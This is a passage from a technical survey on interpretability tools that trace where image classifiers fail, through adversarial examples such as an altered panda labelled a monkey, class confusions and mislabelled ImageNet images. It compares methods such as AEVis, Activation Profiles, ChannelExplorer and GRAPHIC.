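He traced this activation back to a map in layer C that appears to detect monkey faces. The map was active at the top right of the altered panda image, where a dark strip with a lighter patch on each side looks a little like a monkey's nose and cheeks. But the map did not respond to the same strip in the normal panda image, so the strip alone cannot explain the error.

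Further tracing led to a map in layer B that detects the eyes of various animals. It was in the datapaths of both the altered panda and the monkey, and it responded to a small eye-like spot in the top right corner that the attack seemed to have created. E1 reasoned that this false eye was in the right position relative to the strip to complete the layout of a monkey's face.

### Two versions and two root causes

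E1 had already analysed the same altered panda with the first version, so comparing the two papers shows how much his explanation depended on the tool.

| | 2018 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the panda case | 11 altered pandas against 11 normal ones, with monkeys in a separate step | One altered panda, its original and one monkey together |
| Search for critical maps | One layer at a time, with a fast approximation | All layers together, with trained gates |
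| Penalty on size | Square of the number of maps | Number of maps |
| Preference for shared maps | None | Added |
| Overview | A dot for each layer, showing how similar two datapaths are | Three curves |
| Tracing a map to earlier layers | No | Contribution analysis |
| Why the network missed the panda | It did not detect the ears | It did not detect the outline of an ear |
| Why it saw a monkey | A dark strip between two bright ones | A false eye near the strip |

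In 2018, E1 compared groups because one photograph may not represent its class. For instance, the datapath of a picture of a panda's face will probably leave out the map that detects a panda's body. The three-image comparison loses some of this breadth but shows diverging and merging together. The experts told Liu and colleagues that the 2018 dots did not show the overall pattern of merging and diverging intuitively enough and did not let them compare three datapaths.

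With the newer tool, both explanations moved closer to the input. The undetected ear, which was the root cause in the 2018 explanation, became a consequence of the undetected outline in the 2020 one. The explanation of the monkey's face improved similarly, since the first version had stopped at the strip that is also present in the normal panda. The boundary detector's activations depend on earlier layers and ultimately on the altered pixels, so there is no reason to think that the chain ends there. "Root cause" here means the earliest failure that E1 could recognise.

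E1's explanation for the second image in the 2020 study, the cannon, was similar. He traced the network's failure to detect the wheel to an earlier map that had not detected the wheel's shafts. He traced the label "racket" to one map that detected streaks on the ground as a net and another that detected the gun mount as the throat of a racket. He speculated that the attack had blurred the edges of the shafts and strengthened the existing resemblances to a net and a racket's throat.

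These explanations depend on the interpretation of two images by one expert, E1, who also helped to design the tool. He chose the images, decided which layers to open and judged by eye what each map detects. Another analyst might have followed a different map or labelled the same map differently, and Liu and colleagues did not test for this. E1 was cautious about generalising. In 2018 he said that different adversarial examples may be misclassified for different subtle reasons, and that AEVis was valuable because it helped him find those reasons quickly.

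E2's test on VGG-16 in 2018 supports that caution. This network labelled the same altered panda a beagle. A map that detects a beagle's black nose responded to the panda's black ear, so the ear had a strong effect in VGG-16, whereas ResNet-101 went wrong by missing it. The overview was also less useful here because E2 found no obvious merging point. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's low confidence, as it gave "beagle" a score of 0.46 for the altered panda but 0.75 to 1.0 for real beagles. E2 had to choose a layer from experience, which the overview was meant to make unnecessary.

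### How often the pattern appears

Liu and colleagues also tested the method for extracting datapaths on many more images, without human analysts. Since nobody knows the true datapath of an image, they counted how often the extracted datapaths diverged and then merged as expected. At each layer i they calculated

diff(i) = ‖z_alt(i) − z_src(i)‖ − ‖z_alt(i) − z_tar(i)‖,

where z_alt, z_src and z_tar are the gates for the altered image, its original (the source) and a normal image of the wrongly predicted class (the target). The value is the distance to the source minus the distance to the target, so it increases as the altered image's datapath moves away from the source or towards the target. A comparison counts as a success only if diff increases at each of the last eight layers and reaches its maximum at the final one.

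They used ResNet-101 and two datasets from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One contained every image from ten randomly chosen classes, and the other contained ten images from each of 100 classes. They altered every image and compared each one that the network then misclassified with 20 normal images of the predicted class. They ranked these 20 by how closely their datapaths matched the altered image's. The top-5 score is the average number of successes among the five best matches, so its maximum is 5. The maximum is 3 for the top-3 score and 1 for the top-1 score.

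| Score on 100 classes | DGR | AEVis | DGR, successes per comparison | AEVis, successes per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 0.011 | 0.042 | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Top-3 | 0.064 | 0.123 | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Top-5 | 0.123 | 0.209 | 2.5% | 4.2% |

AEVis did better than DGR on all three scores, although its lead fell from nearly fourfold at top-1 to 1.7-fold at top-5. It also did better on the ten-class dataset, except for a tie at 0.025 on the top-1 score for snakes. The highest top-5 score was 0.647, for pizza, which is only about 13% of comparisons.

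The pattern was therefore absent from about 96% of the comparisons on 100 classes. The strict rule may explain much of this, since a comparison fails if diff falls even slightly at one of the eight steps. If diff were equally likely to rise or fall at each step, it would rise eight times in a row in about 0.4% of comparisons. If it had an independent 67% chance of rising at each step, it would do so in about 4%. The AEVis figure is compatible with a general tendency towards the target that is usually interrupted. The smooth change from panda to monkey in the case study is unlikely to be typical.

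The rule also covers only the last eight layers, so it cannot show whether AEVis found the right diverging point, which may lie much earlier. It doesn't require the altered image to end up closer to the target, because diff can rise to its maximum and still be negative. The formula doesn't correct for layer width, so diff can change just because one layer has more maps than the next. Most importantly, the scores measure only how clearly a pattern shows in the extracted datapaths, not whether the error arises at the layer where the datapaths diverge or whether the maps an analyst finds there cause it.

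### A few critical layers or a gradual drift

The two versions of AEVis suggest somewhat different answers to E2's original question. In the 2018 plots for the panda group, the activations of normal and altered images stay almost identical through the lower layers. Their similarity then drops sharply at one layer and keeps falling towards zero, which fits the idea of a critical diverging point. In the 2020 version, the curves start to separate at one layer, show a large gap only in later layers, and merge after that.

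*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar three-way comparison on a much larger sample, 500 pairs of original and altered images. It studies a 12-layer vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The comparison uses the cosine similarity of the representations that the network uses for classification. The representations of the original and altered images were very similar in layers 0 to 2, then diverged slowly in layers 3 to 8 and sharply in layers 9 to 11, where those of the altered images also became more similar to those of their targets.

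This suggests gradual growth followed by a late, rapid separation, with two reservations. Islam and colleagues' attack adjusts an image until its final representation matches the target's, so the representations merge near the output by design. The curves are also averages over 500 pairs, so they would decline smoothly even if each pair separated abruptly at a different layer.

Islam and colleagues then intervened in the network, which Liu and colleagues did not do at the layers identified in E1. They found neurons that were among the most important for the altered images but not for the originals, and weakened those neurons' activations, mainly in earlier layers. With this defence, the network classified 77.8% of altered images correctly without retraining. The result suggests that the damage is already present, and partly reversible, before the layers where the representations differ most.

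## Activation Profiles: finding the layer where two images part

The first version of AEVis placed a dot at each layer to show how similarly the network processed two images there. Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, argue that such dots give too little help in choosing a layer. The distance between two images doesn't show whether that distance is unusual, or whether one image has moved towards another class. Their tool draws each image as a line across the layers, over a background of images from known classes. The analyst looks for the layer where the altered image's line separates from the original's.

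### One number per layer

The line for an image x is its Activation Profile, a list

p(x) = [p₁(x), p₂(x), …, pₙ(x)],

with one number for each of the n layers on display. To find the numbers for a layer, the tool records that layer's activations for every image and uses UMAP to arrange the images along a single axis, so that images with similar activations lie close together. The axes stand upright side by side, and a line joins each image's positions on them.

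A single axis can't always preserve the distances between classes in a layer. If three classes are equally far apart, they form a triangle, but on an axis one of them has to sit between the other two. Nothing in the layer determines which class goes in the middle or which goes at the top. If UMAP ran separately on each layer, it might put the 0s at the top of one axis and at the bottom of the next, and their lines would cross the whole picture even if the classes were arranged identically in both layers.

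*A Generic Model for Projection Alignment Applied to Neural Network Visualization* (Cantareira and Paulovich, 2020) shows this fault on two-dimensional maps of the last two hidden layers of a small digit classifier. Some clusters changed places between the maps, even though the two layers had similar activations and UMAP started with the same settings. Rotating or rescaling the finished maps could not correct the mismatch, so the researchers built the alignment into the projection.

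Their method first divides each layer's vectors by the average length of the vectors at that layer, which puts wide and narrow layers on a similar scale. For each layer t it then minimises

C(t) = (1 − λ) C_projection(t) + λγ C_alignment(t).

The first term is UMAP's usual loss. The second grows as each image moves away from its average position across the displayed layers. The constant λ sets the strength of the alignment, and γ scales the two terms to a comparable size. An image therefore changes position only where the layer's own distances outweigh the pull towards its average. Some distances in the plot will still be wrong, but the errors tend to affect the same pairs of images at every layer, so they are less likely to be mistaken for changes between layers.

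Cantareira and Paulovich compared the method with dynamic t-SNE, which aligns each map only with its immediate neighbours. They measured how much the distances between class centres on the maps differed from those in the original activations. The average error was 0.37 for their method and 0.50 for dynamic t-SNE. They did not resolve how to choose between faithful maps and well-aligned ones. A high λ could flatten a real change. Adding or removing a layer can also shift the lines at all the others, because the method pulls positions towards an average over the displayed layers.

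The background helps the analyst interpret a gap between the two images' lines. If the altered image's line leaves the original's but stays among images of the same class, the gap may be ordinary variation. If it joins the images of another class, the analyst has a candidate for the diverging point. The tool can draw the background as bundled lines or as a histogram on each axis. It can also condense a class into a "fingerprint", a strip that is brighter where many of the class's images share a position.

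### The 0 that became a 9

The first case is a handwritten-digit classifier that reached 99% accuracy. It has four convolutional layers of 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, where a unit is a whole channel. With 2,000 training images as the background, the lines show that classes separate at different depths. Many of the 1s already lie together at the second layer, but the 4s and 9s don't separate properly until the fourth.

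Cantareira and colleagues altered all 2,000 images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps. Accuracy fell to 1.6%. The limit on each pixel's change was a generous 0.3, nearly a third of the full range if pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, as is usual for these digits.

In one example, the network labelled a 0 as a 9 after the attack. The lines for the original and altered images stay fairly close up to the second layer, then separate between the second and third. At the fourth layer, the altered image lies among the 9s.

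The activations also support this reading, which the projection alone can't establish because it can put two points close together by accident. Only one of the eight units in the second layer had a clearly different maximum activation on the two images, but many of the 16 units in the third layer did. In the third layer, activations were stronger at the lower left for the original image and at the centre and right for the altered one. Units 0 and 13 respond to curves like the one at the lower left of the digit 0, and the attack weakened their responses. It also strengthened responses to branching vertical strokes on the right, where a 9 has its stem.

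Many units changed, so the researchers looked for the changes that pointed from 0 towards 9. For each unit k in the third layer, they compared two differences:

a_k(original) − a_k(altered) and mean a_k(all 0s) − mean a_k(all 9s).

Suppose a unit is on average 2 points more active for 0s than for 9s. An attack that lowers its activity by 1.5 moves the image towards the 9s, and one that raises it moves the image away from them. Units 0, 11, 13 and 14 changed in line with the difference between the classes. A ranking by activity would have missed them because they were not the most active units for either class. Units 5, 6 and 7 also changed a great deal, but not in line with this difference, so a ranking by size of change would have included them.

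This is a better filter than size alone, but it doesn't show which units determined the label. The researchers picked the four units from a graph by eye, and some of 16 units would change in the expected direction by chance. They also didn't restore the four to their original activations to see whether the network would answer "0" again.

### The panda that became a kelpie

The second case is MobileNet V2, a photo classifier for mobile devices with 157 layers and about 3.5 million weights. It recognised a photograph of a giant panda with 93% confidence. After 200 steps of PGD had altered the photograph, it labelled the result a kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, with 99% confidence.

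Since 157 axes would be unreadable, Cantareira and colleagues began with 11. Ten of MobileNet V2's blocks end by adding their result to their input, much as a transformer layer adds to the residual stream. They chose these ten addition layers, which are spread fairly evenly through the network, and the final pooling layer, which averages each channel over the image just before the output.

For the background, they chose 2,000 images of king penguins, eagles, golden retrievers, giant pandas and kelpies. A sample from all 1,000 classes would have filled the display with irrelevant objects, and pandas and kelpies alone would have made it hard to tell what a given separation meant.

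The two lines stay close through the first half of the network, then split suddenly between the ends of blocks 14 and 15. Block 15's output is block 14's output plus whatever block 15 computes from it. The lines were still close at the end of block 14, so the researchers concluded that the change arose within block 15. They displayed all of that block's layers and found a clear split at block_15_project.

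In this layer, the units with the strongest outputs were the same for both images, and the changes were in units with mid-range outputs. The researchers took the 20 units that differed most and marked four that also had large outputs. Units 34 and 143 were stronger for the original image, and units 89 and 152 for the altered one. This selection is less convincing than the one for the digits because the researchers assumed that large outputs matter more for the label and didn't compare the changes with the average panda and the average kelpie. They end with generated pictures of the patterns that the four units respond to, but don't explain how those patterns change the label from panda to dog.

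### The search as a procedure

The panda case gives a procedure that works for most deep networks:

1. Collect background images from the correct class, the wrongly predicted class and a few related classes.
2. Select about ten layers spread through the network, each of which feeds into the next. Parallel branches don't fit on a single line.
3. Draw the original and the altered image over the background, and find the interval in which the lines part and the altered one heads for another class.
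4. Display every layer in that interval and draw the lines again.
5. Open the layer where the split appears, list the units that changed most, and check whether their changes match the difference between the two classes' averages.

For MobileNet V2, the first drawing narrowed the search from 157 layers to one block. This works only if the two images separate sharply, because if the gap widened a little at every layer, there would be no interval to enlarge. The second drawing is also a new projection with its own alignment, so gap sizes aren't comparable between the two drawings.

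Cantareira and colleagues name the choice of background as the main limitation. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, random samples of 1,000 images gave profiles similar to those from the complete datasets. For ImageNet, the analyst has to pick the classes, and that choice limits what the lines can show. If the altered panda had resembled a bear at some middle layer, UMAP would still have placed it among penguins, eagles, dogs and pandas. The researchers also warn that the vertical axis has no meaning of its own. Only the distances between lines matter, and whether pandas lie above or below kelpies is a by-product of the layout.

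The paper reports no user study. The researchers discussed the tool's requirements with one machine-learning expert and worked through both cases themselves, so it is unknown whether other people would find the same layers, or find them faster than with a plain table of distances.

*LayerFlow* (2025) applies a similar design to language models. Its workspace has a separate projection for each layer, with lines joining each data point's positions from one layer to the next. Selecting points in one projection highlights them in all the others.

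### Distributions instead of lines

The earlier tool *NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) draws a horizontal bar for each neuron in the layers the user selects, instead of reducing each layer to one number. Position along the bar represents activation, and the bar is more opaque where more images of a class have that activation. The bars show the variation within a class that the averages in ActiVis hide. Single images appear as dots on the bars, so the user can compare an altered image with its original and with whole classes across several layers.

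In the paper's example, an invented security analyst named Rachael studies VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10 to 93% accuracy, and an attack that makes it label a cat as a dog by changing a single pixel. She opens the last two layers because, in her experience, they matter most for performance. The distributions for cats and dogs look much alike. But when she sorts the neurons by their activation on the altered image, many of that image's activations fall well outside the range of most dogs. The unaltered cat stays within the usual range for cats. Rachael wonders whether this mismatch between an image and its predicted class could help detect attacks. Like the cases for Activation Profiles, this example is an illustration by the tool's designers, not a test with users.

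Her altered cat is unlike most dogs even near the output, whereas the altered 0 and the altered panda seem to join their new classes. The attacks and networks differ, but the displays may also explain part of the contrast. On a single axis, an image can land beside the 9s because they are the nearest group, even if its activations are unlike those of any real 9. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives some evidence that PGD images are abnormal in this way. It used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a layer's activations as a small set of active features. In the last of ResNet18's four main stages, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 times in earlier layers. A simpler one-step attack produced almost no increase there, so the effect depends on the attack. When two lines merge, the altered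 image is closer to the new class than to the others in the background, but it may still be easy to tell from that class's real members.

NeuralDivergence has no overview to help users choose a layer, and its display grows with the number of neurons. Activation Profiles would be more useful for finding a layer, and NeuralDivergence for examining it.

Both tools concentrate on single pairs of images. *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020), a later tool from the NeuralDivergence group, summarises many images at once, sometimes more than 900 altered ones for one class. It takes each neuron's highest activation on every image, then finds the median for the altered images and for the normal ones. Subtracting the normal median from the altered one shows how much the attack excites or inhibits the neuron. In one example, the attack makes InceptionV1, another photo classifier, label diamondback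 snakes as vine snakes. Compared with a version five times stronger, a weak version of the attack relied on more neurons that are not typically active for normal images. An analysis at one strength, such as the 0.3 used for the digits, may therefore pick out neurons that matter less at another.

### How sudden the split is, and where it falls

Cantareira and colleagues write that a sudden split appeared in all their experiments, but they don't say how many they ran. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, tested a similar idea on a much larger scale, with four image networks on each of three datasets. They measured the gap between an image and its altered copy at layer k as

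d(k) = ‖z_k(altered) − z_k(original)‖² / D_k,

where z_k is the representation and D_k its number of activations. The growth from one layer to the next is then roughly

A(k) = d(k+1) / d(k).

To learn how much growth is normal, they cropped images, flipped them or added random noise. They set a bound for each step at the average growth under these harmless changes plus three standard deviations. At least one step exceeded its bound for 87.5% of attacked images, but only 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. On average, the largest value of A made up 70% of its sum over all steps.

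These results support the idea that an attack's effect grows abnormally at a few places. The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it uses the raw growth at each step without dividing by the normal growth there. A step that enlarges every difference, including harmless ones, would also score highly.

The position of the largest growth varied with the network and the images:

| Images | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | VGG-11 and VGG-13 |
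|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Last hidden layer to output | Last hidden layer to output |
| CIFAR-100 | Third to fourth stage | Fourth to fifth stage |
| ImageNet | Third to fourth stage | Input to first stage |

An analyst therefore can't assume that a layer found in one network will be the right one in another. Yun and colleagues say the pattern depends on the setting. In the VGG networks on ImageNet, a tiny gap may have grown many times over at the first stage but still been small compared with the distance between classes. Activation Profiles would then show the split at a much later layer.

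*Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that representations of normal and attacked CIFAR-10 images begin to differ in the early layers that extract features, before the layers that classify. It tested two networks, one designed by people and one produced by an evolutionary search, and the differences appeared in both t-SNE maps and a numerical measure.

Block 15 of MobileNet V2 could only enlarge a difference that reached it, so the small gap at the end of block 14 also needs explaining. Islam and colleagues studied the role of such early differences in their vision transformer by neutralising the attack's effect in only some layers. Treating the first layer alone restored high accuracy. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed near zero until the treatment covered layers 3 to 11. The representations had separated most sharply in layers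 9 to 11, but treating only those layers would have left accuracy near zero.

Language models show a similar mismatch when their input contains typing errors. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) measured how far such errors moved each layer's representation. They then restored the error-free representation at one layer at a time and counted how many wrong answers this corrected. In the two models where their restoration method was most reliable, it tended to help most at the layers that the errors had moved least, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent points, but how far a layer had moved was still a poor guide to where a repair would work.

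The same problem arises with single units. Cantareira and colleagues acknowledge that the units that differ most may not be responsible for the classification, and suggest combining their tool with AEVis, which searches for the units that a prediction depends on. The tool in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a simpler correction. It multiplies activations by weights before comparing the normal and attacked images, so a neuron with a large change but a small weight ranks lower.

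## ChannelExplorer: finding the layers where classes are confused

Image classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary photographs. These errors have no unaltered original to compare with, so analysts usually take classes that a network tends to confuse and look for the layer where it can tell them apart. Researchers at the University of Utah built ChannelExplorer for this purpose. An older tool, Blocks, had already led its designers to train a network differently.

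### Blocks: teaching early layers broad groups

A confusion matrix is a table of a classifier's results, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell off the diagonal counts one kind of mistake. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues made confusion matrices for networks trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, then reordered the rows and columns to put similar classes side by side. More than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural things such as animals and plants and one for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. Most of the errors fell into smaller blocks inside these two, so the confusions followed a hierarchy.

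To relate the hierarchy to layers, they trained a linear probe on each layer's activations and made a confusion matrix of its predictions. The early layers could already separate the broad groups almost as well as the output layer, but separating individual classes took deeper layers. But for simple objects such as ping-pong balls, probes on the middle layers of GoogLeNet, a fairly deep network, were more accurate than the network's own output.

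Alsallakh and colleagues then changed how they trained AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012. They attached branches to its convolutional layers and trained each branch to sort the images into groups. The first layer's branch used three broad groups and later branches used more, chosen to suit what each layer could already separate. Training adjusted the weights to reduce errors in both this sorting and the final label. They removed the branches after training, so the finished network was no larger than the standard one.

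The network's first guess was wrong for 34.33% of validation images, down from 42.6%. All of its top five guesses were wrong for 13.02%, down by about a third from 19.6%.

Alsallakh and colleagues credit the hierarchy with the whole improvement. But the branches also give early layers a training signal that doesn't have to travel back through the entire network, which they list as a benefit. They report no test of a network with the same branches but arbitrary groups, which would have shown how much the choice of groups mattered.

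### From channels to a map

Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) object in *ChannelExplorer* that the early layers of modern, much deeper networks extract basic features and don't yet classify, so their tool compares activations directly. Unlike Blocks, they call two classes confused at a layer if their activations overlap there, even if the network goes on to label every image correctly. This definition also lets the tool work on networks that don't classify, because users can define their own groups of inputs.

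The user picks some classes, and the tool picks the images. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues do this by clustering each class's activations and taking one image from each cluster, so that unusual variants are less likely to go missing. The tool then reduces every channel to a single number for the strength of its response. By default this is

S = Σ |I(x, y)|, over positions where |I(x, y)| > T,

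where I(x, y) is the activation at one position and T is a threshold that the tool calculates to separate strong values from weak ones. Suppose a channel has the four activations 3, −3, 0.2 and 0, and T is 1. The plain sum is 0.2, which would make the channel look almost silent, but S is 6. In InceptionV3, the photo classifier used in most of the paper's examples, the last convolutional block is called mixed10. There the summary turns 2,048 grids of 8 by 8 activations into a list of 2,048 numbers.

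S doesn't record where in the picture a channel responds, so a channel that responds on the left for one class and on the right for another gets the same S for both. S also ignores the sign of the activations. The tool normally reads them before the step that sets negative values to zero, so a strongly negative channel counts as strongly active even though the next layer receives nothing from it. About 19% of InceptionV3's channels contain negative values, but the researchers saw no difference in the patterns when they calculated the summaries after that step.

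ChannelExplorer draws a separate map for each layer by projecting the images' lists of summaries. The default projection method was UMAP in the 2025 version and is t-SNE in the revision. Because projection distorts distances, the tool also clusters the images before projecting them and outlines each cluster on the map. A point may lie far from the rest of its class but inside the same outline, which suggests that the projection misplaced it. Two groups may also overlap on the map but belong to separate clusters. The clustering starts from random positions, so users can rerun it to see whether a cluster persists.

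### Counting shared channels

For an exact comparison of two images, the tool lists the channels with the highest summaries for each, taking a fixed share of the layer's channels. It compares the two sets, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The paper shows a pair of images with a score of 193/1,364, or about 0.14. The images share 193 strongly active channels, and another 1,171 are strongly active for only one of them.

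These numbers don't quite fit the formula. Two sets of the same size would have an even total, but 193 + 1,364 is 1,557. The tool must therefore select or count channels slightly differently from the published description.

A score of 0.14 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many channels the tool selected. Two random sets, each containing a quarter of the layer's channels, would share about 1/16 of all channels and together cover about 7/16, giving a score of 1/7, or about 0.14. Scores within one layer are easier to compare because every pair has the same baseline. The tool shows all pairs in a grid, where dark cells between two classes indicate overlap and pale cells within a class indicate that its images differ.

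The tool uses these scores to build a hierarchy for each layer. It averages the similarities between classes and merges the most similar classes into superclasses. It also clusters the images within each class to suggest subclasses.

### Muskoxen, bulls and bison

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues first applied the hierarchy to 50 ImageNet classes at mixed10. It produced groups of fish, birds, other animals and man-made objects using only activations, not the meanings of the class names. They then narrowed the selection to ibex, bighorn sheep, bison, ox and cat, with cat as a baseline. With ten images per class, bison overlapped strongly with ox, and ibex with bighorn, so the researchers merged each pair into a superclass.

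With 20 images per class, the maps also showed two clusters within ox and two within bison. One ox cluster contained mostly muskoxen and the other bulls, which is a sensible division because muskoxen are more closely related to sheep and goats than to cattle. The bison clusters separated images with cold surroundings from those with hot surroundings, so the network may have been responding to snow and grass more than to the bison.

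The researchers used the network to sort the full dataset into the new subclasses, corrected the results by hand and retrained the final layer to recognise 1,002 classes instead of 1,000. The network could now make two finer distinctions, but its accuracy and speed stayed the same. The AlexNet that Alsallakh and colleagues had retrained, by contrast, made fewer errors.

A class with two clusters is not necessarily a problem for the network. Alsallakh and colleagues had seen such hidden subclasses in Blocks, for example among mushrooms, and explained that the final layers can combine different features into one label. *ChannelExplorer* says that Blocks finds only superclasses, but Blocks has a separate window where users can follow subclasses from layer to layer.

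### Tigers among the tiger cats

A class that splits in two can also be a sign of mislabelled images. In ImageNet, "tiger cat" means a domestic cat with a striped coat. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues loaded 50 images of the class and found a small cluster of tigers, which have their own ImageNet class, far from the main cluster. The small cluster appears on the maps from mixed8 to mixed10. The researchers describe the distinction as noticeable after mixed9, where some channels respond to only one of the two groups.

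*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) confirms the finding, reporting that tigers make up a significant portion of the class in both the training and validation images. People also use the name "tiger cat" for certain wild cats, which makes consistent labelling difficult. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) also found the tigers, by grouping images according to the concepts behind a network's predictions.

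Mistakes like this are common. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reported that 12.3% of the wildlife images in ImageNet are wrongly labelled. A single successful case is therefore weak evidence of how many of them ChannelExplorer would find. The map alone also can't identify a wrong label, because muskoxen, snowy bison and tigers all show up as a second cluster. The user has to open the images to see whether the cause is a subtype, a background or a labelling error.

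### Idle channels and generated scenes

ChannelExplorer can also help find channels that contribute little. A heat map has a row for each channel and a column for each image, with the channels ranked by how much their responses differ between classes. At mixed10, the lowest-ranked channels often responded to the borders or corners of the image. Removing the lowest-ranked 74% of the channels lowered a standard accuracy score on 50,000 validation images only from 0.500 to 0.498, and the network ran 12.1% faster on an ordinary processor.

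In the last use, the researchers gave Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, 100 descriptions of places and mapped the activations of one middle block near the end of the process. Natural and urban scenes formed separate groups. A deliberately vague prompt, "A large open space during day", was placed near the natural scenes, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that the model defaults to natural scenes. However, one prompt is weak evidence for a general preference, and some neighbouring points on the map represented scenes with no visible resemblance.

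### Nine students and four tasks

Nine graduate students who had taken a course in deep learning evaluated ChannelExplorer. The paper's abstract calls them "expert users". Four worked with deep learning, two studied computer science and three came from other fields. One of the paper's authors led each one-hour session. The students examined InceptionV3 with five images each of white sharks, tiger sharks, Persian cats, Egyptian cats and African hunting dogs.

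| Task | Students' judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Guess which images the network may confuse | A particular white shark with a tiger shark, and a Persian cat with an Egyptian cat | 7 of 9 |
| Choose a confusing image on the map, then move back from the output to find where the confusion lessens | Layers mixed6, mixed7, mixed9 and mixed10 | Disputed between the two versions of the paper |
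| Find the two classes with the most overlap | White shark and tiger shark | 9 of 9 |
| Find the class whose own images differ most | Persian cat (5 students) or white shark (4) | Split |
| Find channels that respond to the wrong things | Channels in the bottom half of the heat map | 9 of 9 |

The third and fourth rows belong to one task, which used the grid of Jaccard scores.

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues name the same layers in both versions of the paper but draw different conclusions from the search for a layer. In 2025, they wrote that the students' responses "widely varied" and that the tool could locate only a range of possible regions, not the exact faulty layer. In the revision, they write that all participants identified a similar range and that users can consistently localise layers with poor separation.

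The earlier interpretation is safer. InceptionV3 has 11 blocks, named mixed0 to mixed10, and the students' choices were spread over the last five. The students had started at the output and worked backwards, so they were likely to choose blocks near the end whatever the maps showed. The researchers say they expected no single correct outcome, so the study measures agreement and can't show whether anyone found the right layer.

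The channel task was also easy to pass. When the researchers removed all the channels the students had chosen, the network performed as before. But it had also performed almost as well without the bottom 74% of channels, so nearly any choice from the bottom half would probably have had the same result.

The researchers concluded from the students' experience that users need a solid understanding of neural networks. The grid of scores and the heat map also become hard to read beyond about 50 images.

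### GRAPHIC: a confusion matrix for every layer

In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) return to training a probe on each layer. Their method, GRAPHIC, treats each probe's confusion matrix as a graph of classes. The arrow from class s to class t is weighted by the share of images of s that the probe labels t, and the graph leaves out correct answers. An algorithm then looks for communities, which are groups of classes that are confused with each other more often than expected from their total numbers of errors.

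The probe can learn from two kinds of label. Its training minimises

L = λ · CE(z, y) + (1 − λ) · CE(z, ỹ),

where z is the probe's prediction, y the true label, ỹ the label that the network itself gives, and CE the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from a label. With λ = 1, the probe is an ordinary one, trained on the true labels. With λ = 0, it imitates the network's own decisions, mistakes included. Fröhlich and colleagues prefer this setting for studying what the network has learned.

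They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, to about 70% accuracy. At the second of the network's four stages, the probe often labelled flatfish as men, but not men as flatfish. Many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding the fish. By the last stage, the confusion was visible only on close inspection, so an analyst who looked only at the output could easily have missed it.

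Another strong arrow led from maple trees to oaks. The maples in the dataset often have red or yellow autumn leaves and the oaks are mostly green, so the researchers suspected that the network relied on colour. They recoloured five images of each tree. The network then correctly labelled one maple that it had previously called an oak, and all the recoloured oaks became less likely to be labelled "oak". The test was small, with ten images, but it changed the suspected cause and measured the effect, which ChannelExplorer's examples with oxen and tigers do not.

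Some confusion comes from the images rather than from a faulty layer. The classes man, woman, boy, girl and baby formed a tight community, so Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 people to label the same images. The people made fewer errors than the network, but they also mixed up boys, girls and babies. Many of the pictures are too small or ambiguous for anyone to be sure.

### What a probe finds and what a map finds

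A probe scores each layer on images the probe was not trained on, so small changes between layers can be measured. Fröhlich and colleagues found that the early layers of a vision transformer first became better at separating the classes and then got worse as training continued, while ResNet-50's layers improved and levelled off. Such a gradual decline would be hard to detect from a series of maps. The matrix also shows the direction of a confusion, as with the flatfish, whereas a distance or a Jaccard score is the same in both directions.

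Overlap can also make classes look less separable than they are. If two images each have 100 strongly active channels and share 95 of them, their Jaccard similarity is 95/105, or about 0.90. A probe may still be able to tell the two classes apart perfectly from the few channels that differ. But the probe may rely on channels that the network ignores, even when the probe is trained on the network's own labels.

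The main advantage of a map is that it needs no labels. ImageNet has no muskox class, so a probe trained on its labels would put muskoxen and bulls in the same class, and its confusion matrix could show a perfect result for that class even though it contains two distinct groups. The map shows both groups and lets the user open the images. A probe might also have revealed the problem with the tiger cats, because ImageNet has a tiger class and the probe would probably have put some of them in it.

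Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, combine a picture with a score. Their tool links any two images whose activations lie closer than some threshold, then raises the threshold step by step and draws how the resulting clusters merge. Since it finds the clusters in the original space, no projection can distort them. The labels come in afterwards, to find the threshold at which the clusters match the classes best. The score is

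Q = 0.7 P + 0.3 H,

where P is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their cluster, and H is the share that lie in the largest single piece of their own class. P alone would be useless, because it reaches 1 when every image forms its own cluster. In a vision transformer that sorts CIFAR-10 images with 96% accuracy, the classes merged quickly at layer 9 but stayed apart much longer at layer 11.

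## Reading a language model's answer at each layer: errors in counting letters

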